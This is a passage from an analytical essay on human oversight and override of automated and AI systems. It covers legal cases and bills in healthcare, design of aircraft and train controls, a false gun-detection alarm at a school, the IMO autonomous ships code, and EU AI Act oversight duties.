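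Whether the override was careless depends on how common overrides were. *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* (Kelman, 2022, Kaiser Health News) reports conflicting evidence. Vaught said that nurses had to override the cabinets constantly at the time because of problems with new software, and that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks earlier. Both may be true, since nurses could have kept overriding the cabinets out of habit after the problems were fixed.

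Vaught admitted the mistake to her colleagues and managers as soon as it came to light, and did not change her account to protect herself. The hospital dismissed her and reached a confidential settlement with the family. Kelman reports that the hospital did not tell regulators about the error, though the law required it to, and that its report to the medical examiner attributed the death to natural causes without mentioning vecuronium. Federal inspectors learned the facts from an anonymous tip in 2018.

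Prosecutors then charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. She had already lost her nursing licence and was sentenced to three years' probation. Nobody prosecuted the hospital or its managers.

### What a just culture would have done

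A just culture is a policy of treating honest mistakes differently from recklessness, so that people will report what they did. In the best-known version, by the safety engineer David Marx, managers should console someone who made an inadvertent error, coach someone who took a risk they didn't recognise or believed was acceptable, and punish someone who consciously disregarded a serious and unjustified risk.

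The psychologist James Reason adds a substitution test, in which we ask whether another nurse with similar training would have done the same in the same circumstances. If the cabinets were as troublesome as Vaught said, her override passes, and the right response to it was to coach her and repair the cabinets. Her failure to read the vial fails the test, because most nurses would have read it. But failing the test does not make a mistake reckless. She was distracted, was talking to a trainee, and by every account believed she was holding a sedative.

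The jury apparently agreed that she had not consciously run the risk, since it rejected the charge of recklessness. A just culture would therefore not have punished her, but Tennessee's law allowed a conviction for gross carelessness even if she was unaware of the danger. Many people would agree with the law here. She passed over several plain warnings, and a patient's safety should not depend on whether a nurse happens to be paying attention. A hospital can address part of this worry without a prosecution by removing a nurse from duty until it is sure she can work safely.

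Organisations usually apply the policy to junior staff, and the managers who apply it may have mistakes of their own to hide. By Marx's categories, knowingly breaking a legal duty to report a death is worse than misreading a vial, because it is deliberate. Concealment makes almost any fault worse, and in this case it also delayed fixing a system that other nurses were using. An outside body should classify the managers' conduct as well as the nurse's.

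Nurses around the country said after the verdict that they would be less willing to admit errors, because much of the evidence against Vaught came from her own admissions. Whether they have reported fewer errors since then is hard to measure. Kentucky responded in 2024 with a law that protects health workers from criminal charges for ordinary mistakes, but not for gross negligence or for wanton or intentional misconduct. Even under that law, a prosecutor could have argued that Vaught's conduct was not protected.

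### The Right to Override Act

Two bills from 2025 and 2026 tried to protect clinicians who decide against an AI system's recommendation, such as a nurse who sees that it is unsuitable for her patient and fears the consequences of saying so. Neither bill would have helped Vaught, who was using a cabinet with a fixed list and had made no clinical judgement that the list was wrong.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025 as S. 2997. The bill would require every health employer that uses automated systems to let professionals override an output whenever they judge it appropriate for the patient. The employer could not punish them for doing so, including by dismissal, a worse schedule, a lost promotion or a poor performance review.

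An employee who complained to the Department of Labor under the federal aviation whistleblower law would have to show only that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same without that act.

The bill would also restrict override data, meaning any record of how closely staff follow the system's outputs. An employer's policy would have to forbid sharing such data about a named professional, or about a group small enough for others to work out who is in it. Exceptions would cover informing a patient about a decision in her care and legal proceedings about malpractice, negligence or other violations. The employer could still study how well the AI performs.

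The case for this restriction is that a nurse who knows her manager receives a weekly list of her overrides will make fewer of them, including justified ones. But findings like those on the bail judges, who differed widely in how well they overrode an algorithm, count against it. A hospital cannot coach the clinicians who override badly, or learn from those who do it well, unless someone is allowed to look at individual records. The bill has no exception for coaching or confidential peer review, and it would be better with one.

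The protection is also limited to clinicians who override a recommendation. It doesn't cover those whose employer punishes them for following one that turned out to be wrong. It applies only to employment. The bill states that it gives no protection against malpractice or negligence claims, so a nurse could keep her job after an override and still lose a lawsuit over it.

LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists three sponsors for the bill, all Democrats. As of late August 2026, it showed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate health committee. The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, has since released his own draft bill on how federal agencies should review and pay for medical AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). He is taking comments on it until 1 December. S. 2997 will lapse if Congress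 does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### California's AB 2575

California's bill got much further, passing both houses on 31 August 2026 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text, which had two parts.

The bill's first rule concerned lawsuits. It would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical AI system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the system was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's fault and the harm, so the defendant owes nothing. The rule would not have applied in malpractice suits against the licensed clinicians who treated the patient.

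The bill would not have made developers liable for everything a nurse did, because defendants would have kept their other arguments, including comparative fault, which divides responsibility among several parties. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and a jury finds the developer 70% at fault and the nurse 30%. Under the bill, the developer could not have avoided paying by arguing that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause, but the court could still have divided the sum by fault, so that the developer paid $700,000.

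The second part forbade employers to retaliate against a worker "based solely on" her overriding an AI output or relying on one. Unlike the federal bill, it protected both choices. She still had to meet the standard of care and follow her employer's written policies, except a policy of always deferring to the system. That exception would have mattered to a nurse in Adam Hart's position, if the bill covered the system that issued the sepsis alert, because his hospital's protocol required him to act on the alert.

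Supporters of the bill wanted to keep companies from using clinicians as a crumple zone, though they did not use the term. National Nurses United (2026) said the bill would stop developers from scapegoating a health worker to escape liability. Assembly Member Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, argued that employers press staff to defer to these systems, and staff then take the blame when the advice fails. Her statement appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 2575* (2026).

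The opponents included hospitals, insurers, technology companies and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. The California Hospital Association made their main argument in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to senators dated 18 August. It argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review, and that a hospital would risk liability if it responded to a harmful override with peer review or discipline. The association also objected to the cost of detailed disclosures, which it said would fall most heavily on hospitals serving poor communities.

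Legislators amended the bill three more times after that letter, and the final text contained no disclosure requirement. It also let the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced the rule, consider an employer's other reasons for acting, such as poor care. That change weakens the objection about discipline but does not remove it. If a hospital punished a nurse whose override harmed a patient, they could still dispute whether it punished her for overriding or for bad judgement. The commissioner would have had to settle the dispute, and could hardly do so without judging the medical decision itself.

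Newsom made much the same point. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, he doubted that the commissioner had the expertise to judge clinical standards and thought the "solely" test impractical. Employers seldom discipline someone for just one reason, so the test would have been easy to evade. Amendments meant to answer opponents had added the word to the bill in April. The federal bill's test, whether the override contributed to the punishment, would have avoided this problem but made employers more anxious about disciplining anyone who had recently overridden a machine.

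The governor's veto message did not discuss the ban on the superseding-cause argument, as the physician Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Nobody outside his office knows whether he objected to it. He signed AB 1979, which from January 2027 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians use their own judgement when AI informs a patient's care. The law gives clinicians the final decision but not the protection from retaliation that AB 2575 would have added.

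California law prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But after the veto, a developer or hospital can argue that the clinician's failure to override the system broke the chain of causation. That argument may often fail, because courts are reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and years of research on automation bias make it foreseeable that clinicians will follow a wrong recommendation. Even so, a patient's lawyer will have to prove this in each case, and the trial will centre on the clinician's conduct.

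## Designing oversight that allows an override

California's new law gives clinicians the final decision when AI informs a patient's care. But that right is useless if they have no way to stop the AI, or if they learn too late that they should.

### What makes an override real

An officer can really override a machine only if she has a working control, enough information, enough time, the competence to use the control, and authority to act without asking first. Suppose Mira is the attendant on a driverless metro train. The computer has stopped the train in a tunnel because it has lost track of the train ahead, and an electrical fire has started under the last carriage. The next platform is 400 metres away, and Mira wants to drive there. Any one of these defects would stop her:

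- *Control.* The manual-drive button sends a request to the computer that stopped the train, and the computer refuses it.
- *Information.* Her panel shows only the word "hold". She can't tell whether the computer has lost a signal or detected people on the track.
- *Time.* Switching to manual takes six minutes, and smoke will fill the train in four.
- *Competence.* She last drove a train three years ago, in a training yard, and has forgotten how to release the brakes.
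- *Authority.* The rules require permission from the control room, and her radio does not work in the tunnel.

In each case she has the other four things, but they don't help the passengers. If each of the five is independently present 90% of the time, all five are present together only 59% of the time. If the radio works in 20% of tunnels, the figure falls to 13%, and extra training can't raise it above 20%.

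An officer's authority to override an order can depend on another person's approval, as long as the officer can get it before the time to act runs out. The American nuclear clause requires a senior operator's approval, which is reasonable when that person is normally close at hand.

Gaube and colleagues give a similar list of preconditions, but add that the overseer must notice the relevant information and interpret it correctly, so putting it on a screen is not enough. She must also be willing to intervene, which depends partly on protecting her from retaliation. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a legal analysis of new rules for autonomous ships, Leite Neves da Luz uses the term "capability gap" for cases where someone is responsible for a machine but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it.

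### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

Designers can also limit what an operator can do with a control. In Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers interpret the pilot's stick movements and enforce hard limits. In normal operation, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity) or raise the nose until the wing stalls. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel resists, but the pilot can bank further by using more force.

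A hard limit lets a pilot react without hesitation. If a mountain appears ahead, she can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will give her the steepest safe climb. With a soft limit, she has to judge how far past it she can go.

Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific in 1985 after its crew lost control. Pulling out of the dive put about 5 g on the aircraft and damaged its tail, but everybody survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery. Defenders of hard limits reply that a limit on bank angle would have stopped the aircraft from rolling over. Both may be right, since one side is describing the recovery and the other the loss of control.

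Hard limits fail badly when the sensors behind them fail, as happened on Lufthansa flight 1829. The crew responded by switching off air-data units, and the next month the European aviation regulator ordered airlines to add a similar procedure to their flight manuals. Airbus pilots can therefore override the limits, but only by following a procedure that takes some knowledge of the system, whereas a Boeing pilot can do it directly with the flight controls.

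A frightened or tired person may not be strong enough to overcome a soft limit. The 737 MAX's software was not a soft limit, but the co-pilot on the flight from Bali found the column too heavy to hold back. Any resistance that designers add must be light enough for the weakest qualified pilot to overcome for as long as the fault might last.

Accident records don't settle which approach is safer, because the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

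### When a machine should resist or exclude an override

Making a machine harder to override is useful if it stops mistaken overrides more often than correct ones. Suppose officers try to override a machine 100 times, and are wrong 80 times and right 20 times. If nothing hinders them, they make 80 mistakes. If the machine can't be overridden, it makes 20. Suppose the designers instead add a stiff control and a warning, which deter 70 of the 80 mistaken attempts and five of the 20 correct ones. That leaves ten wrong overrides and five wrong machine actions, or 15 mistakes, the fewest of the three designs. If the control and warning deterred only 60 of the mistaken attempts, there would be 25 mistakes, and it would be better to prevent overrides entirely.

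Designers have the strongest case for leaving out an override when nobody could have a good reason to use it. A radiotherapy machine cuts off its beam when somebody opens the treatment-room door, and nobody needs to irradiate a patient with the door open. Leaving out the override is also reasonable when the machine has to act faster than a person can think and failing to act would be worse than acting wrongly. It is much harder to defend if the machine depends on one sensor, or if a mistaken action could kill people.

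The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a very assertive automatic system that still gives the pilot the last word. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have fainted in a hard turn. Since 2014 the Air Force has fitted many F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which works in four steps:

1. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
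2. It calculates the last moment at which a pull-up would still clear the ground.
3. If the pilot has not acted by then, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.
4. Once the aircraft is clear, it returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can stop the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick. The switch doesn't reduce protection when the system is most needed, because an unconscious pilot cannot press it. In 2016 the Air Force released a video of the system saving a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

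Acting at the last moment also keeps the system from interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would ruin so many attacks that they would turn it off. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The remaining risk is that a conscious but disoriented pilot presses the switch because he is sure the aircraft is climbing. The designers accepted that risk so that a pilot could stop the system if its map or its estimate of the aircraft's position was wrong.

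### Options short of refusal

Gaube and colleagues work through the oversight of AI in air traffic control, where nobody can make the machine safe by stopping everything, because aircraft cannot park in the sky. Theirs is an illustration and not any country's procedure. Suppose the software advises a controller to turn an airliner 30 degrees right to avoid another aircraft, and she suspects that there is a thunderstorm on that side. She has six options:

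- *Accept* the advice as it stands.
- *Override* it with her own solution, such as a descent.
- *Modify* it, for example by ordering a turn of ten degrees.
- *Verify* it by asking the pilot what his weather radar shows, or by consulting a supervisor or ground staff.
- *Disable* the function that proposes turns, for the time being, and work by hand.
- *Escalate* the problem to technical support, or log it for engineers to examine later.

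Letting the controller verify or modify an automated order is more useful than offering only a choice between obeying it and stopping the machine, because the controller may doubt only one detail. Verifying an order resembles the duty to query a doubtful military target. Modifying one needs more care than it seems to, since a smaller turn may avoid a storm but not another aircraft.

In this scheme, controllers and supervisors can immediately override the software in their own sectors, and disable it if it malfunctions. Gaube and colleagues also note that this could fail if controllers are too busy to check the software, or if a controller and her supervisor each think the other is responsible for checking it. Disabling a function also requires people who can still do its work, and many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system just good enough to get every aircraft down.

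### A design for the driverless train

Mira's train needs a manual-drive control that she can use quickly in a fire but is unlikely to use by accident or out of impatience. At Union Station in 2025, the controls worked the same way for an impatient operator as they would have in an emergency.

*A guarded control.* A handle sits behind a cover that Mira has to break. It connects directly to the motors and brakes, so the computer that stopped the train cannot block it. A separate device limits the train to 15 km/h. At that speed she reaches the platform in about a minute and a half, and she can stop within roughly 15 metres of seeing a train ahead, including her reaction time. The limit makes a mistaken override much less dangerous, so she doesn't need to be very sure the track is clear.

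Breaking the cover sends an immediate message to everyone whose work depends on the train standing still. It goes to the control room, nearby trains, staff on the next platform, anyone working on the track and whoever controls the tunnel's fans, which might otherwise blow the smoke towards the passengers. The message gives the train's number, direction and destination, and Mira does not have to wait for a reply.

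The train automatically records the computer's order, the sensor readings, the speed and the time, and a microphone lets Mira add her reason as she drives. Neither she nor her managers can alter the record. Gaube and colleagues recommend such tamper-proof logs for air traffic control, along with tools that replay an incident.

*Limited scope and duration.* The handle works only for this train, in one direction, as far as the next platform. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes that every intervention should end after a set time or event, so nobody could forget to switch the automation back on. The user would clearly see that it had taken over again. His examples are mild, such as a driver who pauses automatic parking while small children walk past.

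Automation that resumes on its own in an emergency can be deadly, as it was on the Lion Air flight from Jakarta. When Mira's override ends, the train should therefore stay where it is until she and the control room agree to restart the computer. A plane can't stop in midair, so an override in flight should continue until the pilot cancels it.

Reviews should cover failures to override as well as overrides. Suppose the computer gives 1,000 orders in a year and 50 are wrong. Attendants override 20 of the wrong orders and 10 of the right ones, so they make 10 mistakes by overriding and 30 by obeying. A company that reviews only overrides will find a quarter of these mistakes, and its staff will learn to obey to avoid being interviewed.

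Reviewing the obeyed orders is harder, because there are 970 of them and most were fine. A random sample of 50 would contain only one or two wrong ones. Reviewers would find more by choosing orders that conflicted with another sensor's reading, that staff had queried, or that came shortly before a near miss. They can also put faulty orders into simulator sessions and count how many the attendants catch. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check.

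### The cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

Even a correct decision to override an alarm can fail if the people acting on the alarm don't know about it. At about 7 pm on 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift home with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software, which searches camera images for guns, identified the bag of Doritos he was holding as a gun.

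Under the school district's procedure, as The Banner describes it, trained safety staff look at the image and either validate or cancel the alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody does anything. Staff in the school building receive the alert too, but only for their awareness. The district gave this timeline:

- *7:04 pm:* Omnilert sent the alert.
- *7:05–7:06:* Safety staff reviewed it and cancelled it.
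- *7:17:* The school's principal reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- *7:23:* Police arrived, having received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers pointed guns at the teenagers, none of whom had a gun, and handcuffed Allen. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four and searched one, but the students say in their legal complaint that officers handcuffed and searched them all.

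The human review took about two minutes and reached the right answer. The review mattered a great deal because the alarm alone was very weak evidence. The state's inspector general for education found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, according to The Banner. But when the principal passed on the original alert, police responded as if nobody had looked at the picture.

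Accounts differ on who learned of the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Omnilert says they all learned of the cancellation too. The complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026), says that an automatic notice went to all the original recipients, but that the principal did not acknowledge it and later opened the first alert and forwarded a screenshot. WMAR-2 News reports that the inspector general found she had not seen the notice. If so, she did not know about her colleagues' decision and did not override it, although the lawsuit says she did. No court has ruled on the allegations.

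Sending a cancellation is therefore not enough. If each of 15 people has a 5% chance of missing one, the chance that at least one of them misses it is about 54%, and any of them can pick up a phone. Several changes would have helped:

- Anyone who opens a cancelled alert sees the cancellation across the picture, so that a screenshot carries it too.
- The system keeps notifying each recipient until that person acknowledges the cancellation, and a member of staff phones anyone who does not.
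- Whoever forwards an alert includes its reference number, and the police dispatcher checks its current status before sending officers.

The last of these matters most, because the officers who went to the school were not necessarily among the ten who had received the alert. The inspector general also pointed out that the district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved. So a cancellation has to reach everyone who heard about the alarm, including people who were not on the original list.

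The district first responded by reminding staff of the procedure in their annual safety training. Training may help, but a cancelled alert will still look exactly like a live one to a busy principal. The superintendent said that the program had done its job, which was to raise an alert for people to check (CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). That fairly describes the software but not the whole system, which was meant to send armed police only to real guns.

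Omnilert comments in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule would be too strict, because safety staff may cancel an alert wrongly. A principal who sees a gun through her window must be able to call the police at once. She should make a new report, describing what she saw and mentioning the cancelled alert so that officers know one reviewer has already disagreed.

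### Notice, secrecy and a dangerous authority

Automatic notice also removes most opportunities to hide an override. Breaking the cover alerts the control room, so Mira doesn't have to decide whether to report the override, remember to do it, or find the courage. Sham compliance becomes difficult too. If head office in Tokyo had been able to see a meter on the seawater hose at Fukushima, Yoshida could not have pretended to stop pumping.

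When an override is made openly, superiors may reverse it even though it is justified. Designers can reduce this risk by separating the power to know about an override from the power to reverse it. The control room would learn of Mira's override immediately, but two people would have to agree to stop her train, and their names and reasons would go into the same record. Managers who know something she doesn't, such as that people are on the track, could still stop her within seconds, while those who merely dislike the breach of procedure would have to record that as their reason.

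A lock that nobody else can undo would go too far. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines fitted cockpit doors that a person inside could keep locked even if a colleague outside entered the emergency code. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out this way, then flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

Sometimes the controlling authority is the danger, and the right design depends on the reason. If intruders have taken over a control room's computers, the machine should be able to disconnect from that room. The new rules for autonomous ships provide for a separate mechanism to cut off a compromised control centre. The ship then enters a safe condition planned in advance and stays in it until a secure centre or somebody on board takes control.

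If the authority is honest but mistaken, notice of the override should also go to a body that does not answer to that authority, such as a regulator or a fire service. This makes it harder for managers to hide a justified override, or to invent one.

No design can deal with an authority that intends to kill people, because that authority also chooses the design. The soldier who lets prisoners escape and reports them dead would give them away if his equipment reported his position. Reporting overrides by default is a good rule for railways, hospitals and power stations, whose managers want everybody to survive. But it should not be used to justify removing every manual valve and unconnected switch, because somebody may one day need to override an order without being reported.

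### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers cargo ships with little or no crew and the centres on land that control them. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

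Every ship under the code should have one human master at any time, who is responsible for its safe operation and has the means to intervene. The master may work from the control centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. At a handover, the new master should have time to understand the ship's situation before taking responsibility.

The code states nearly all the requirements of a real override. Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it, with "ample time and sufficient information". They also need suitable qualifications and training. The navigation system's override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system. In an emergency, the master and other designated people should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

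The code is vaguer about authority. It tells companies to consider maintaining "the principle of the overriding authority of the master" when they write their safety procedures. This adds little to the older maritime clauses, which already protect a master's decisions and still apply. It also doesn't solve the problem that a master on land cannot override anything if the connection fails. The ship then has to rely on its planned safe condition instead of her judgement.

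Some of the other provisions match the design for Mira's train. An action taken on an alert at one workstation should be visible at all the others concerned, which it was not in practice at Kenwood. Ships should also log enough to reconstruct both human and automated decisions, but they need to keep the data for only 30 days. Yoshida's false record stood for more than ten weeks, so a company should keep the data on any override until somebody has reviewed it.

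Friedman (2026), working from a draft of the code, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The final text largely avoids a logical contradiction because it defines autonomous equipment as able to decide on control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A system can be able to work alone and still let somebody interrupt it. But there is a practical conflict, because the code expects people always to be ready to take over, while owners will buy such ships partly so that fewer people have to watch them.

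IMO members will use the years before the binding version to gain experience with the code. Leite Neves da Luz suggests they test overrides under time pressure and study the ones that fail. They may learn more this way than by counting voyages without accidents.

### What Article 14 adds, and when it applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the ships code. It requires providers to design high-risk AI so that overseers can override and stop it, understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover four of the five requirements fairly directly. Neither expressly guarantees overseers enough time, although a system that left them none could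 hardly meet Article 14's general requirement for effective oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage and safety components in water and electricity supply. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

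Article 14 will also not apply directly to many of the machines that officers override in emergencies. The Act exempts military systems and leaves AI in aircraft, trains and ships' equipment mainly to the European laws on those products. Legislators and regulators are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws. The rules for Mira's train will therefore depend on railway law, although a hospital's triage program will have to satisfy Article 14.

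### Whether requiring oversight protects bad systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and made two objections. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding only those. Second, because officials assume that people can do this, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable to use and shift the blame for failures from agencies and suppliers to front-line staff.

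Suppose a program makes 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 decisions, and a regulator will allow ten. The supplier promises that human overseers will catch 80% of the errors, which would leave four, so the regulator approves the program. In practice the overseers catch 25%, or five errors, and 15 remain. Without the promise of oversight, the regulator would have rejected the program, and those 15 errors would not have happened.

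Most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations, which supports Green's first objection. The hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many of a faulty program's mistakes, which is partial evidence against it. Green's survey concerned government decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, where an error may never become visible. A pilot whose aircraft keeps pitching down in level flight has much clearer evidence that something is wrong.

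Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine that case and approve or reject it. Green does not propose removing people from the process, but his approach puts the burden on the institution instead of on the person overseeing the algorithm.

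His proposal fits emergencies well, with one addition. Before a metro company counts Mira as a safeguard, it should have to measure how often attendants like her notice a dangerous order and stop it in time, using realistic, unannounced drills. If they stop one in four, the regulator should assume she will do the same and judge the rest of the system accordingly. She should still keep the handle, because even an unreliable last resort can save a trainload of people, but the company should not be allowed to use her presence to justify running a train that is unsafe without her.
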